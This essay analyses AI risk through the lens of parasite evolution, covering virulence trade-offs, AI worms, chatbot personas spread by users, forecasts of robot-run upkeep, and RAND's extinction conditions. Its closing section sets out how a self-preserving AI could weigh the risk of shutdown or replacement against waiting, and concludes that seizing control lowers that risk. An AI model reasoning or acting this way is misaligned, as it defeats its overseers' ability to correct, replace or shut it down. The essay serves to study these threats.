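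The most successful strain kills half its hosts, which is restrained only in comparison with strains that kill more. If transmission (β) grows as some other power *k* of harm (α), with *k* below 1, the most successful strain kills a fraction *k* of its hosts. *The virulence–transmission relationship in an obligate killer* explains that if transmission rises ever more steeply with harm, the most successful strain is as deadly as possible.

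The model also implies that a treatment that clears infections faster can favor deadlier strains, because killing the host then cuts short an infection that would soon have ended anyway. Suppose treatment raises the recovery rate γ from 0.09 to 0.29. At first, the strain with α = 0.10 kills only 25 percent of the hosts it infects. But the best value of α is now 0.30, and a strain that reaches it again kills half the hosts it infects. This offsets part of the treatment's benefit, but fewer hosts still catch the disease because R₀ falls from 3.2 to 1.8.

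The evidence for this model is patchy. The classic case is the myxoma virus in rabbits. *The adaptive evolution of virulence* (Cressler, McLeod and colleagues, 2015), a review of the field, found surprisingly few demonstrations of the trade-off. Tests of the model's predictions have also had mixed results. In several experiments, parasites whose hosts died early evolved to be more harmful, as the model predicts, but in another, the parasite became milder when 80 percent of the hosts were replaced.

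### Being noticed can matter more than killing the host

In *Death is overrated*, Kennedy (2023) argues that for most diseases, host death is too rare to hold the parasite back. Under the model, a variant that infected 1.1 people a day would outcompete a cold virus that infects one person a day and kills almost nobody, even if the variant killed 9 percent of its hosts. That would make it about as deadly as the SARS virus of 2003. No cold virus has ever evolved this way, so something other than host death must restrain it.

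Kennedy's candidate is detection. People who feel ill stay at home, and others avoid them. If hosts notice a fraction *D* of infections and those infections then spread less by a fraction *f*, the formula becomes

R₀ = βN(1 − *fD*) ÷ (μ + α + γ).

A variant that keeps its average host at home for one day of a five-day illness loses a fifth of its transmission, so it has to be 25 percent more infectious than the original to spread as much. The effect can be large in practice, as in the 2009 influenza pandemic, when people with flu-like symptoms cut their daily contacts by 75 percent.

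When defenders remove AI programs from other people's machines at random, they raise γ, which favours programs that exploit each machine harder before they lose it. Removing programs in response to damage instead favours those that do less damage. If each unit of harm in the earlier example also brought three extra units of removal, the best value of α would drop from 0.10 to 0.025. But as Kennedy says of diseases, this works only while harm and detection are correlated. A program that quietly copies a company's records, for example, does harm that the company may never notice.

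### When restraint fails

A parasite that can wait outside its host loses less when the host dies. Biologists call this idea the "curse of the pharaoh", after Lord Carnarvon, who died after entering Tutankhamun's tomb. According to Cressler and colleagues, the first mathematical models supported it only while an epidemic was growing or shrinking. Later models supported it in more cases, such as when the parasite spreads only after its host dies. Among 16 human respiratory pathogens, deadlier ones such as smallpox and tuberculosis tend to survive longer outside the body than milder ones such as the common cold. A comparison of 16 viruses that infect bacteria found the opposite pattern.

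An AI's saved weights are like a dormant germ. The AI could lose every machine it was running on and start again years later from a copy on a disk, but somebody or something would have to load the copy, just as the germ needs a new host to come along.

Natural selection also favors restraint less early in an epidemic, when uninfected hosts are plentiful and spreading fast is a bigger advantage. Cressler and colleagues describe an experiment with a virus that can either burst a bacterium and spread to others or insert itself into the bacterium's DNA and pass to its descendants. The strain that mostly burst its hosts did better at first, but the strain that burst fewer took over once most hosts were infected. A new kind of AI worm would likewise start out with plenty of uninfected machines on the internet.

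Even a parasite that does nothing to limit its harm may die out before its host species does. In the example above, R₀ is 3.2, so once deaths have cut the number of hosts to about a third of the original, each infection causes fewer than one new infection on average and the disease fades. *Mechanisms of disease‐induced extinction (2005)*, a review by de Castro and Bolker, notes that the simplest models always give this result for a parasite with a single host species whose spread depends on how crowded the hosts are. This gives the hosts some protection against extinction but very little against mass death, since two thirds of them may die before the disease fades.

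Disease can still cause extinction, and according to the review, studies of real populations most often mention two conditions under which it does. One is a small population, which chance events can wipe out. *Infectious disease as a driver of declines and extinctions* (McCallum, Foufopoulos and Grogan, 2024) gives the example of *Partula turgida*, a Polynesian land snail that had already vanished from the wild when a parasite killed the last known individuals in a colony at London Zoo.

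The other condition is a reservoir, a second host that carries the parasite with little harm. The parasite can then destroy one species while surviving in another. One example is the chytrid fungus, which attacks the skin of amphibians. *Amphibian fungal panzootic causes catastrophic and ongoing loss of biodiversity* (Scheele, Pasmans and colleagues, 2019) linked it to the decline of at least 501 species. Of these, 90 are confirmed or presumed extinct in the wild, and another 124 have lost more than 90 percent of their numbers.

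The fungus probably came from Asia, and trade in amphibians helped to spread it. It infects many species, some of which tolerate it, and tadpoles can carry it in their mouthparts. Its spores swim, so a rare frog can catch it from a pond without meeting another frog of its species. The declines peaked in the 1980s, but scientists did not identify the fungus until 1998.

The chytrid fungus needs hosts, but not any particular species. An AI might likewise need some people without needing most of them. If it could run on one country's power stations and chip factories, its dependence would give it no reason to spare people in other countries.

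### Which host an AI would have to spare

The parasite model fits best when each host is a single machine. *N* is then the number of vulnerable machines, γ is the rate at which owners clean them, and α is the rate at which the program makes them unusable. A program that ran a television box until it overheated would lose that box. But a program can harm a machine's owner without harming the machine. The same program could keep the box working well while using it to defraud the family that owns it.

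If an AI's host is the company that pays for its servers, and the AI bankrupts it, the AI has to find another company. It may survive because there are many companies, although few have enough hardware to run a very large model.

Human society is a different kind of host because there is only one. R₀ counts how many further hosts a parasite reaches, and an AI that destroyed society would have no other host to move to. Having only one host would not by itself make an AI restrained. Parasites became restrained through selection rather than by understanding their situation, because strains that killed too quickly left fewer descendants over an enormous number of infections. AI has no such history with societies, and an AI could make the fatal mistake on its first attempt. Any restraint would have to come from its training or its planning, and an AI that plans can also estimate how long it will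 need people.

Several AI systems living off the same society could behave worse than one. When unrelated strains compete inside a host, a strain that holds back leaves more for its rivals. Cressler and colleagues report that in rodent malaria, the most damaging strain came to dominate mixed infections. Closely related strains are more likely to evolve restraint, because what one leaves behind helps its relatives. Copies of one AI with a shared goal might resemble related strains, while systems belonging to competing companies or governments would be more like unrelated ones.

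### Software does not have to follow the trade-off

Natural selection requires copies that differ, pass on their differences and spread at different rates. Copies of a weights file are normally identical, and every generation of the Toronto worm used the same model. Selection could act on agents that edit their own files, as OpenClaw agents can. Until that happens on a large scale, the harm a program does will depend mostly on its makers, its training and its instructions.

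The assumed link between harm and transmission is also weaker in software. A biological virus damages cells because it uses them to reproduce, but a computer worm often has separate code for spreading and for doing damage. WannaCry, for example, could have spread without encrypting any files. If harm brings no extra transmission, programs that leave their host machines unharmed do better under the formula, since α appears only in the denominator, which is reassuring about programs that evolve through undirected variation and selection.

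The comparison with parasites is much less reassuring about programs that somebody designs or that can plan. Such programs could spread harmlessly for months and then do their damage everywhere on the same day. No germ can do this, because it has no way to coordinate with other infections. A developer can also build a program that spreads widely and never does any harm, as most software companies try to do.

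### Partners that cannot separate

Some parasites and hosts become partners. In *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, Rainey and Hochberg (2025) suggest that people and AI could come to depend on each other so closely that evolution would act on the pair as a unit. *Between Cooperation and Convergence*, from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, compares this to the ancient merger of two microbes that produced complex cells.

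The idea depends on demanding conditions. In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, Rainey (2023) argues that children would have to inherit their parents' relationship with AI, for instance by receiving a device loaded with algorithms from their parents' devices. Combinations of person and AI would also have to differ in ways that affected how well they reproduced.

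A parasite that passes only from parent to child should evolve to be milder, because it can spread only if its host has children. Cressler and colleagues find strong experimental support for this prediction. Present-day AI spreads differently, because a company releases one model to hundreds of millions of unrelated customers. The model's success depends on sales and usage, not on whether its users have children.

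People might not want even a successful merger. Many of life's great transitions "involved a loss of autonomy", according to a press release from Informationsdienst Wissenschaft, a German science news service. For example, the mitochondria in human cells descend from bacteria that once lived independently, but they now supply the cell's energy and cannot leave. People in that position would be safe from extinction by AI for as long as the AI needed them, but it could still have taken over.

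In *Your smartphone is a parasite, according to evolution*, Brown and Brooks argue that phones take users' time, attention and personal information for the benefit of technology companies and advertisers. A phone does little to maintain itself, since its user charges it every night and pays for its replacement. The parasite, if there is one, is arguably the business behind the phone, which has its own goals and employees.

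According to *Australian National University's Smartphones*, Brown thinks that users need to be able to detect and respond to exploitation, but that phones often exploit them covertly. Users have also handed tasks such as memory and navigation to their phones, which makes the phones hard to give up. Brown and Brooks therefore favour collective action over individual willpower, and *The six-legged smart phone*, a reprint of their article, cites Australia's ban on social media for children as an example.

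### Chatbot personas that users spread

*The Rise of Parasitic AI*, a September 2025 LessWrong post by Adele Lopez, describes something closer to an infection. Lopez read through hundreds, perhaps thousands, of Reddit accounts whose owners believed they had "awakened" a conscious being in a chatbot. Most cases began with ChatGPT's GPT-4o model, and the number of cases jumped around the start of April 2025. Lopez calls these chatbot characters Spiral Personas because so many wrote mystical texts about spirals.

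In a typical case, the user introduced the persona on Reddit and then posted more and more text the chatbot had written. Many users shared "seeds", prompts meant to bring out a similar persona in somebody else's chatbot. Lopez tried a few, and about half worked. Others made "spores", files that preserve a particular persona so a user can restore it later, sometimes on another company's model. Like the OpenClaw agents, these personas can move without anyone moving the model's weights, but here people do the copying by hand.

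Lopez considers most of the cases parasitic, mainly because the personas reinforced their users' false beliefs, although some seemed harmless and one may have prevented a suicide. A reader objected that these users acted willingly, out of sympathy for what they took to be a suffering mind, and that calling them hosts explains as little as calling Christians carriers of an infectious text. Lopez replied that consent is irrelevant, since an ant might feel happy while a fungus controlled it.

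Lopez is right that a willing host can still come to harm. But Lopez infers most of the harm from what people wrote online and gives no count of how many were worse off. The reader also identifies a real gap, because nobody can predict which texts will spread without knowing why people want to pass them on.

A later post, *Persona Parasitology*, tries to turn the analogy into predictions. It argues that the parasite is the pattern of text that gets copied, and that the persona is more like a symptom. A persona could therefore be sincerely kind while the text behind it spread in a harmful way. The post expects the harm to depend on how the text travels:

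- Personas that rely on a long private relationship should be fairly mild, because they need a user who keeps coming back.
- Personas that get users to post in public can do more harm, since the user only has to function long enough to post.
- Text that spreads by entering the training data of future models can do the most, because it no longer needs the original user at all.

The last case is another example of the curse of the pharaoh. The post also says that if the personas still all looked alike in late 2026, selection among them was probably weak, which would count against its argument.

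These personas owned no hardware and paid for nothing. OpenAI ran the servers and users publicized them, so OpenAI could remove the personas' main host by withdrawing one model. It retired GPT-4o on 7 August 2025, and Lopez saw the phenomenon decline that month. But many users grieved as if a friend or lover had died and campaigned for the model's return, and OpenAI brought it back within days.

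## When machines could do the upkeep, and whether an AI would wait

Unlike a virus, which will always need cells, AI systems could stop needing people if machines could do the work that people now do for them. Forecasts of when this could happen differ by decades. The date matters partly because an AI that could plan might put off a conflict until it could manage without people.

### What a self-sufficient AI would have to do

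Cotra proposed self-sufficient AI as a milestone in a January 2026 blog post, partly because people kept arguing over whether artificial general intelligence had already arrived. Under Cotra's definition, the AI systems and their machinery must be able to keep multiplying indefinitely without people. The machines must already be in place, so an AI that is merely able to run power stations does not qualify while people still run them.

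Just to keep running, such a population would need robots to repair and eventually replace its power lines, buildings and chips. To grow, it could first make its software more efficient and fit more copies on the same hardware, but then it would have to build chip factories and power plants. Over longer periods it would run out of some raw materials and need substitutes, and its industry might heat or pollute its surroundings. It might also have to prepare for rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms, which can damage power grids. Cotra thinks all this would take science far beyond what people know today.

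The word "indefinitely" makes Cotra's definition hard to meet. Machines that could run for 20 years before exhausting their supply of some essential part would fail it, even though 20 years is a long time in a conflict.

Cotra's newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, also describes a much lower threshold called adequacy, which a sector reaches when machines working alone can first produce any output. Farming has not reached it. Tractors and combine harvesters raise yields greatly, but if nobody could do any farm work, output would fall to zero, just as it would have in the year 1000. Parity comes later, when losing the machines would slow a sector more than losing the people. The last threshold is supremacy, when human involvement only makes the results worse, as it now does in chess.

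Adequacy would not be enough to keep an AI running. Suppose that 25 percent of its servers fail each year and that machines, without human help, can make only enough new ones to replace 5 percent of the total. Production would be adequate, but the number of servers would fall by 20 percent in the first year. To be self-sufficient, the machines would have to replace every kind of part at least as fast as it wears out.

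Cotra expects AI research to pass these thresholds before AI production does. Production includes everything from power plants to chip factories. Research might reach adequacy within a couple of years, parity a couple of years later and supremacy within another year. The resulting systems would probably learn new skills, including how to operate robots and mining equipment, from far less data than today's systems need. Production would then mainly require building enough machines for the AI to control. The main dispute is over how long that would take.

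### Hands, minds and worn-out elbows

Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years and says it might exist within five. Lee's median forecast is 50 years. In the Asterisk interview, Lee gives it less than a 10 percent chance of happening within 20 years and a 10 to 20 percent chance of never happening.

Lee's caution comes from years of reporting on robots. Six years before the interview, Lee went to see Starship's delivery robots, wheeled boxes that bring people lunch at four miles an hour. They worked well and seemed about to appear everywhere. Starship has grown a lot since then, but its robots are still not everywhere, even though they needed no great breakthrough. Similarly, Waymo's self-driving software handled 99 percent of cases correctly a decade ago, but the remaining cases took much longer than people had expected.

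Tens of thousands of humanoid robots already exist, and Cotra suspects that their main shortcoming is the AI that controls them. If so, better AI could quickly make the existing bodies useful. Lee doubts that the bodies are good enough, especially the hands. A human hand is full of touch sensors and can pick up a fragile object without crushing it, which is harder for a robot than dancing. The interviewer, Clara Collier, mentioned roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that engineers lack sensors to record what a hand feels, so robots have no such data to learn from.

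Engineers are working on ways to collect data on how people use their hands. In *Import AI 480*, Clark describes Tactus, a thin knitted glove from Meta that measures fingertip force and hand position while its wearer handles objects. Clark imagines a rogue AI paying people to wear such gloves so that it could guide their work while learning from it. But recordings of skilled handwork are of limited use to a robot if its fingers keep breaking.

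Tesla's Optimus robot has problems with both hardware and software. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* that production rose from a few dozen a week in the spring to several hundred a week in August. The hands were fragile, and most of the robots stayed inside the company for testing and training. Those working in its factories did specific programmed jobs in supervised areas.

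In October, Elon Musk said that Tesla would not deliver Optimus to outside customers until around the end of 2027, because the hands, the durability and the AI all needed more work. *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026) explains that the fingers have to be soft enough for delicate objects yet survive constant wear, and that they cannot heal as skin does. Tesla also lacks the data to train the robots, so it plans to have 10,000 to 20,000 of them practise tasks.

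Lee concedes that clumsy hands might not matter much if robots were cheap and reliable, since people could redesign machines with bigger knobs. Durability is therefore the more serious obstacle. A human body can work for decades, but if a robot's elbow motor wears out after a week and the robot has to go back to the factory, hardly anyone will find it worth buying.

Durability has a large effect on numbers. If factories make *P* robots a year and each lasts *L* years on average, the number of working robots eventually settles at

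*W* = *P* × *L*.

Musk wants to build a robot that does not wear out after a month of use. Factories making 100 million robots a year would keep about 8 million at work if each lasted a month, and a billion if each lasted ten years.

### How fast the number of robots could grow

Manufacturers shipped more than 13,000 humanoid robots in 2025, according to the research firm Omdia, cited in Fortune (2026). They shipped over 38,000 in the first nine months of 2026, including more than 16,000 in the third quarter, according to another firm, Counterpoint Research, cited in Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026).

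Counts of humanoid robot shipments are rough. For the first half of 2026, ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives one worldwide estimate of 19,100 and another of more than 22,000, while a Chinese industry alliance claimed over 30,000 for Chinese companies alone. Shipments nearly quadrupled from a year earlier by both worldwide estimates.

If production starts at *N*₀ robots a year and doubles every year, it reaches *N* a year after

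*t* = log₂(*N* ÷ *N*₀)

years. Cotra mentions a starting point of 10,000 a year, from which annual production would reach 100 million in about 13 years. The starting point is already out of date. TechNode (2026) gives a projection of 60,000 for 2026 and 500,000 by 2030, and IDC (2026), a market research company, similarly expects more than 510,000 by 2030.

| Robots made in the starting year | Yearly growth | Years until production reaches 100 million a year |
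|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Doubles | 13.3 |
| 60,000 | Doubles | 10.7 |
| 60,000 | 1.7 times, as the 2030 projection implies | 14.0 |
| 60,000 | 4 times, roughly the latest rate | 5.4 |

No industry grows fourfold every year for long, and suppliers of motors and gears would have to expand just as quickly. Tesla's suppliers were already struggling to maintain quality at a few hundred robots a week. Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a working prototype to between 100 million and a billion good robots, which is close to the time doubling would take. Lee thinks that period has not begun, because nobody has a working prototype yet.

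The way these robots are used supports Lee. Counterpoint Research found that over 60 percent of those shipped in the first half of 2026 went into entertainment and performance or into research and data collection. TechNode's figures put more than 70 percent in "industrial and commercial" uses, but that category may well include robots that perform at shopping centres. Most of the growth in the third quarter came from parks, shops and other public places. Work such as greeting shoppers is little evidence of whether a robot could repair a substation in the rain.

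Even so, Lee said a rapid rise in the number of humanoid robots would be a sign that he was wrong, even if the robots were "not amazing". By that test, developments in 2026 favored Cotra's side. Figures for the robots' repair costs and working life would be more informative than another shipment count.

### Unwritten skill and the last one percent

Good robots would still need to know what to do. Lee imagines that everyone in the chip industry disappears, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. The rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because the textbooks leave out things that thousands of workers know, such as which setting stops a particular machine from failing.

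Cotra has two answers. Companies may already have trained AI systems on this knowledge, since automating the work would be profitable. Or the AI systems may learn so well that they can read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. But trial and error could be slow even for a very intelligent AI, because an advanced chip takes about three months to pass through a factory, and someone who changes an early step may have to wait that long to see the full result. An AI could reduce the delay by running many trials at once and simulating others, but it could not avoid it entirely.

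Lee and Cotra disagree about whether automation would be profitable. Lee questions whether chip factories would run much faster without people, since they have probably automated most routine tasks already and keep staff to handle breakdowns. Cotra replies that the profit would come from building more factories. AI companies want more chips than the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC can make, and Collier points out that plans to build factories in America keep running into a shortage of trained workers. Lee accepts that more factories would be profitable but suspects that the main shortage is of expertise, which robot arms don't supply.

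Lee's best argument is that the profit motive could bring the economy very close to running without people and leave it there for decades. A machine bolted to the floor may do 95 to 99 percent of a job, while a person carries parts to it and repairs it. The owner has then saved most of the wages and has little reason to pay for a robot that does the rest. Lee watches humanoid robots in particular because they are the machines most likely to take over the remaining tasks.

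Cotra expects general-purpose robots to solve this. Language models learned to write essays, answer history questions and program at around the same time, because developers trained them on a very broad mixture of text. Robots trained on a broad mixture of physical work might likewise learn odd jobs that nobody would have bothered to automate one at a time. Cotra also doubts that regulation or habit would delay the AI industry by more than a couple of years once the technology was ready. The remaining disagreement is about whether a general-purpose robot becomes cheaper than keeping a person on call at each site.

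Machines might be able to do the upkeep without humanoid robots. Cotra can imagine superintelligent systems directing laboratory research that produces tiny, partly biological machines able to copy themselves from common elements such as carbon and oxygen. Fix allotted a billion years to something similar, but was assuming an artificial cell left to evolve, while Cotra has deliberate design in mind. Lee compares the problem to building a bird. Engineers can make aircraft that outperform birds in some ways, but they are nowhere near making one that flies as efficiently and lands on a branch. Lee thinks a technology with the body's ability to heal might take decades to develop, even with a lot of clever AI. There is no prototype to examine, so neither Cotra nor Lee can offer much evidence.

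### How much a factory can make for itself

Engineers studied machines that build more machines long before anyone worried about AI doing it. In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how a machine could copy itself. It follows instructions on a tape to build another machine, then copies the tape and gives the copy to the new machine. In one version, the machine assembles the new one from ready-made parts stored around it. Like Schwitzgebel's robot, which orders its legs from a factory, it doesn't make the components.

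In 1980, a NASA study group addressed the components in its design for a factory on the Moon. Rockets would deliver a "seed" of about 100 tons of machinery, which would mine lunar soil and build another factory from it in about a year. The group emphasized closure, which in this field means the share of a production system's needs that it makes for itself. Biologists use the word for the way an organism's parts maintain one another.

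If a system's closure is *c*, each unit it builds uses 1 − *c* units of imports. One imported unit therefore supports

1 ÷ (1 − *c*)

units in all. Closure of 90 percent gives 10 units, and 99 percent gives 100. The last few percent matter most, since going from 99 to 99.9 percent cuts the need for imports to a tenth.

An AI that lost its human suppliers would have only the imported parts already in warehouses. Suppose it has a million robots that last five years each, so it must replace 200,000 a year. At 99 percent closure, that uses up imported parts worth 2,000 robots a year, and a stockpile worth 10,000 robots lasts five years. At 90 percent closure, the same stockpile lasts six months. High closure would therefore give an AI that was not yet self-sufficient time to learn to make the missing parts.

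However, a single percentage can be misleading. Space mission planners tend to measure closure by weight because weight is expensive to launch. Chips weigh almost nothing, so a factory could make 99 percent of its own weight and still be unable to make a processor.

Electronics come last in a more recent plan from NASA's Kennedy Space Center, which Clark summarises. It would send 41 tonnes of equipment to the Moon and build an industry in six generations over a few decades. With only 12 tonnes, the industry would be a hundredth of the size and about eight years behind. The first generation makes gases, water, crude alloys, ceramics and solar cells. Plastics and rubber come later. From the third generation on, the robots' frames are made on the Moon, but their cameras, computers, motors and sensors still come from Earth. Only the sixth generation makes all its electronics locally.

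The plan's early lunar chips would be cruder than Earth's. That is acceptable for controlling an excavator but would be a much bigger handicap for an AI, which runs on chips, the component that takes longest to make locally. An AI on Earth would start with far more, including existing mines and factories and enormous numbers of finished chips. But the lunar industry would have human engineers helping it throughout, partly by operating its robots remotely.

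### RAND's condition for extinction

The RAND team that studied extinction risk in 2025 started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. According to Vermeer in Scientific American, the researchers asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to. They found that it might be able to if it had four capabilities. The one that concerns upkeep is the ability to "survive and operate without human maintainers", in the wording of the technology news site The Sociable.

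This condition is easier to meet than Cotra's. RAND's AI would have to keep working until it had killed the last survivors, which might take years, but it would not have to multiply forever. Solar power, a large stock of spare GPUs and some capable robots might be enough. An AI could therefore wipe out humanity before it could make a single chip, and would then slowly decline.

Vermeer thinks that none of the scenarios could happen by accident, but that someone might unintentionally create an AI with all four capabilities. The team still opposed stopping AI development, because people value its benefits. The team recommended reducing the number of nuclear weapons, restricting the most potent greenhouse gases and watching more closely for pandemics. These precautions would help whether or not the AI could maintain itself.

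### Would killing everyone be suicide?

A post by AI Impacts, a group that studies the long-term effects of AI, gives a fuller version of the "mass suicide" argument in *The AI apocalypse myth*. The post responds to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had compared losing to a powerful AI with a scene in which "everybody on the face of the Earth suddenly falls over dead". AI Impacts argues that if this happened in something like today's society, the AI would soon die too.

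A clever AI might believe it could run the grid and make chips itself, but it could not be sure without trying. According to the post, people would notice an AI running its own chip factory far more easily than they would notice it lying about its aims. The AI also could not easily persuade or coerce everyone with the necessary skills, because they are spread across the world.

The point about testing is strong against an AI that prepares in secret, but weaker if companies do the testing for it. Cotra expects chip and power companies to automate as fast as they can, and an AI managing their factories would learn from ordinary records which jobs still needed a person, without arousing suspicion.

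One reply is that an AI may not care whether it survives. The post argues that an AI with long-term goals must survive to pursue them, while one without such goals has less reason to seize everything. But some cases fall in between. An AI might have a task it could finish in a month, before its hardware gave out, or a person might have told it to kill everyone. The post acknowledges that some people commit murder-suicide. An AI could also misjudge what it needs. The AI that runs the Stockholm café sometimes fails to order bread in time, and a more powerful system with similar lapses might overlook its dependence on the people who deliver its diesel.

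Another reply is that an AI need not be self-sufficient on the day it acts, as long as it is confident enough that it can become so before its supplies run out. AI Impacts puts the life of a GPU at five to seven years, so the AI would not need a chip factory immediately. Stored fuel would also last longer if only data centres were using it. One reader commented under the post that it overlooked partial solutions like these, and that the interesting question is how much longer than "zero days" an AI would need people. But robots able to keep some power supply running would have to be ready at the start, because the grid would fail within days.

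The post's argument also applies only to killing people. Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly take over the world and keep firm control while still depending on people for important physical work. An AI that did this would not cut off its own electricity, so the risk of destroying itself would not deter it.

### The arithmetic of waiting

Suppose an AI does want to survive and is not yet able to manage alone. Waiting has a cost, because its developer may shut it down or replace it in the meantime. If this happens with probability *r* each year, and the AI needs *T* years to become self-sufficient, the chance that it lasts that long is

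(1 − *r*)^*T*.

With *r* at 10 percent and *T* at ten years, the chance is 35 percent. If the AI thought it had a 40 percent chance of succeeding today, it would do better to act now, even though it would probably succeed later if it were sure to last the ten years.

| Yearly risk of shutdown or replacement | Five years, which Cotra thinks possible | Ten years, within which Cotra thinks it likely | Fifty years, Lee's median |
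|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 90% | 82% | 36% |
| 10% | 59% | 35% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 3% | 0.1% | Practically zero |

The bottom row may be the most realistic for a single model, since AI companies often release a successor within a year. Slow progress in robotics keeps AI dependent on people for longer, but it also leaves a planning AI with less to gain from waiting.

That does not mean an AI would try to kill everyone early. If useful robots were 50 years away, an attempt now would almost certainly fail because the AI would lose power. By this calculation, an early attempt to take control looks better than an early attempt at extinction, because people would still be there to do the maintenance.

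The AI also doesn't have to choose between acting today and waiting the full ten years. It could decide again each year. If its chance of success is *a* now and would be *b* next year, waiting one more year is better when

(1 − *r*) × *b* > *a*.

With *r* at 10 percent, an AI that has a 20 percent chance of success now should wait if it expects more than about 22 percent next year. A rapid spread of robots could easily raise its chances that much. But the robots might not help this model if its developer had given its work to a better one by then.

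If the next model has the same goals, it will keep pursuing them, so the current model loses little by being replaced. *r* should therefore include only the risk that a model with different goals replaces it. A developer could also lower *r* by storing retired models instead of deleting them, though a stored model would gain little unless it expected someone to run it again. Escaped copies would also lower *r* if people failed to find them.

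The calculation treats every outcome as complete success or complete failure. An AI might get much of what it wants by working honestly for people or bargaining with them, and it would lose that if people caught it in a failed attempt. Waiting might not guarantee success, since people would be improving their defences and rival AI systems in the meantime. The calculation also applies only to an AI that has lasting goals, estimates these probabilities and acts on them. Many systems may have no such goals, and one that did could get the probabilities badly wrong.

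Taking control would lower *r*, because the AI would then have much less reason to fear replacement. If the yearly risk fell to 0.1 percent, the AI could leave people running the power stations and have a 95 percent chance of lasting the 50 years that Lee thinks the robots might take.
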